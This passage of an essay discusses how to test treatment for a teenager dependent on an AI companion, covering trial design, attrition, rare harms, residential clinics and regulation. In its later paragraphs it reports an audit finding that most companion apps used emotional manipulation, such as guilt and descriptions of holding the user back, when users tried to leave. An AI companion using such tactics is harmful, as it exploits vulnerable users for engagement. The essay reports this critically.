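| 0.3 | 175 | 219 |

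The larger trial is more realistic because both groups get therapy, which should shrink the gap between them. In the 2026 German school trial, CBT beat a media literacy course by only 0.30 among high-risk students. Recruiting extra people doesn't remove the bias from attrition, so the researchers would need to work hard to find those who drop out.

Even 438 teenagers would be too few to rule out rare but serious harms. If 63 teenagers in one group of the smaller trial were followed up and none had attempted suicide, the true risk could still be as high as 4.6%, by the same calculation that applies to a wilderness program with no deaths. Clinics would have to keep recording such harms long after the trial ended.

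The trial also couldn't show that the therapy works, because everyone gets it and regression to the mean would make both groups look better. Testing that would take a third group that starts treatment later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) gives a reason not to assume the answer. It describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. The companion users were told to chat and weren't seeking help for dependence, so the result is weak evidence about Beth, but the trial shows that researchers can run randomised trials with companions.

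Residential clinics should meet at least the standard that Cramer and Wanner set for wilderness research. A clinic that charges $1,000 a day could begin by doing a one-year follow-up of everyone it admits, including those who leave early, and letting outsiders publish the results.

### Objections to this caution

A trial like this could take four or five years from the first grant application to the last follow-up, and AI companions will have changed by then. Parents in a crisis can't wait that long, but treatment for depression and family sessions can start now, and teenagers who join the trial are treated from the first week. A crisis doesn't make an untested residential program more likely to work. Frightened parents are also poorly placed to judge a sales call, which is a good reason to have an independent assessor.

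The objection about teenagers who refuse all help is harder to answer. Some are refusing the therapist their parents chose, or fear that their parents will hear what they say. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants adolescents of any age to have access to confidential medical advice without parental consent, and a teenager who won't go to family therapy might accept that. Parents can also get help without their child. Some teenagers will still refuse everything, and a few may lose a year of school while adults keep offering help. The case for accepting this serious loss is that research on compulsion doesn't show that force would have prevented it, and force has led to deaths in closed programs.

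Treatment may also excuse companies that could change their products. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit which found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, including guilt and descriptions of physically holding the user back. In a general sample of people, these tactics significantly increased engagement. It would be odd to spend 12 weeks teaching Beth to resist pleas that a company could remove from its app. Removing them would also protect teenagers who never see a therapist.

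Regulators have forced such changes before. Chen and Hiniker point to the dating company Match Group, whose "someone likes you" notifications led people to buy subscriptions. A permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission now restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires it to simplify cancellation. Namvarpour and colleagues want companion apps to let users control what the chatbot remembers and help them disengage in a healthy way.

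Beth should still get treatment, since a better goodbye message won't bring back her friend. Treatment could also make it easier to hold companies responsible. With the teenagers' permission, the trial's researchers could record what each companion said when its user tried to leave and pass the worst examples to regulators. A levy on companies could reasonably pay for the trial, but the companies shouldn't choose the researchers or the questions, or the trial could repeat the problems of industry-funded wilderness research.
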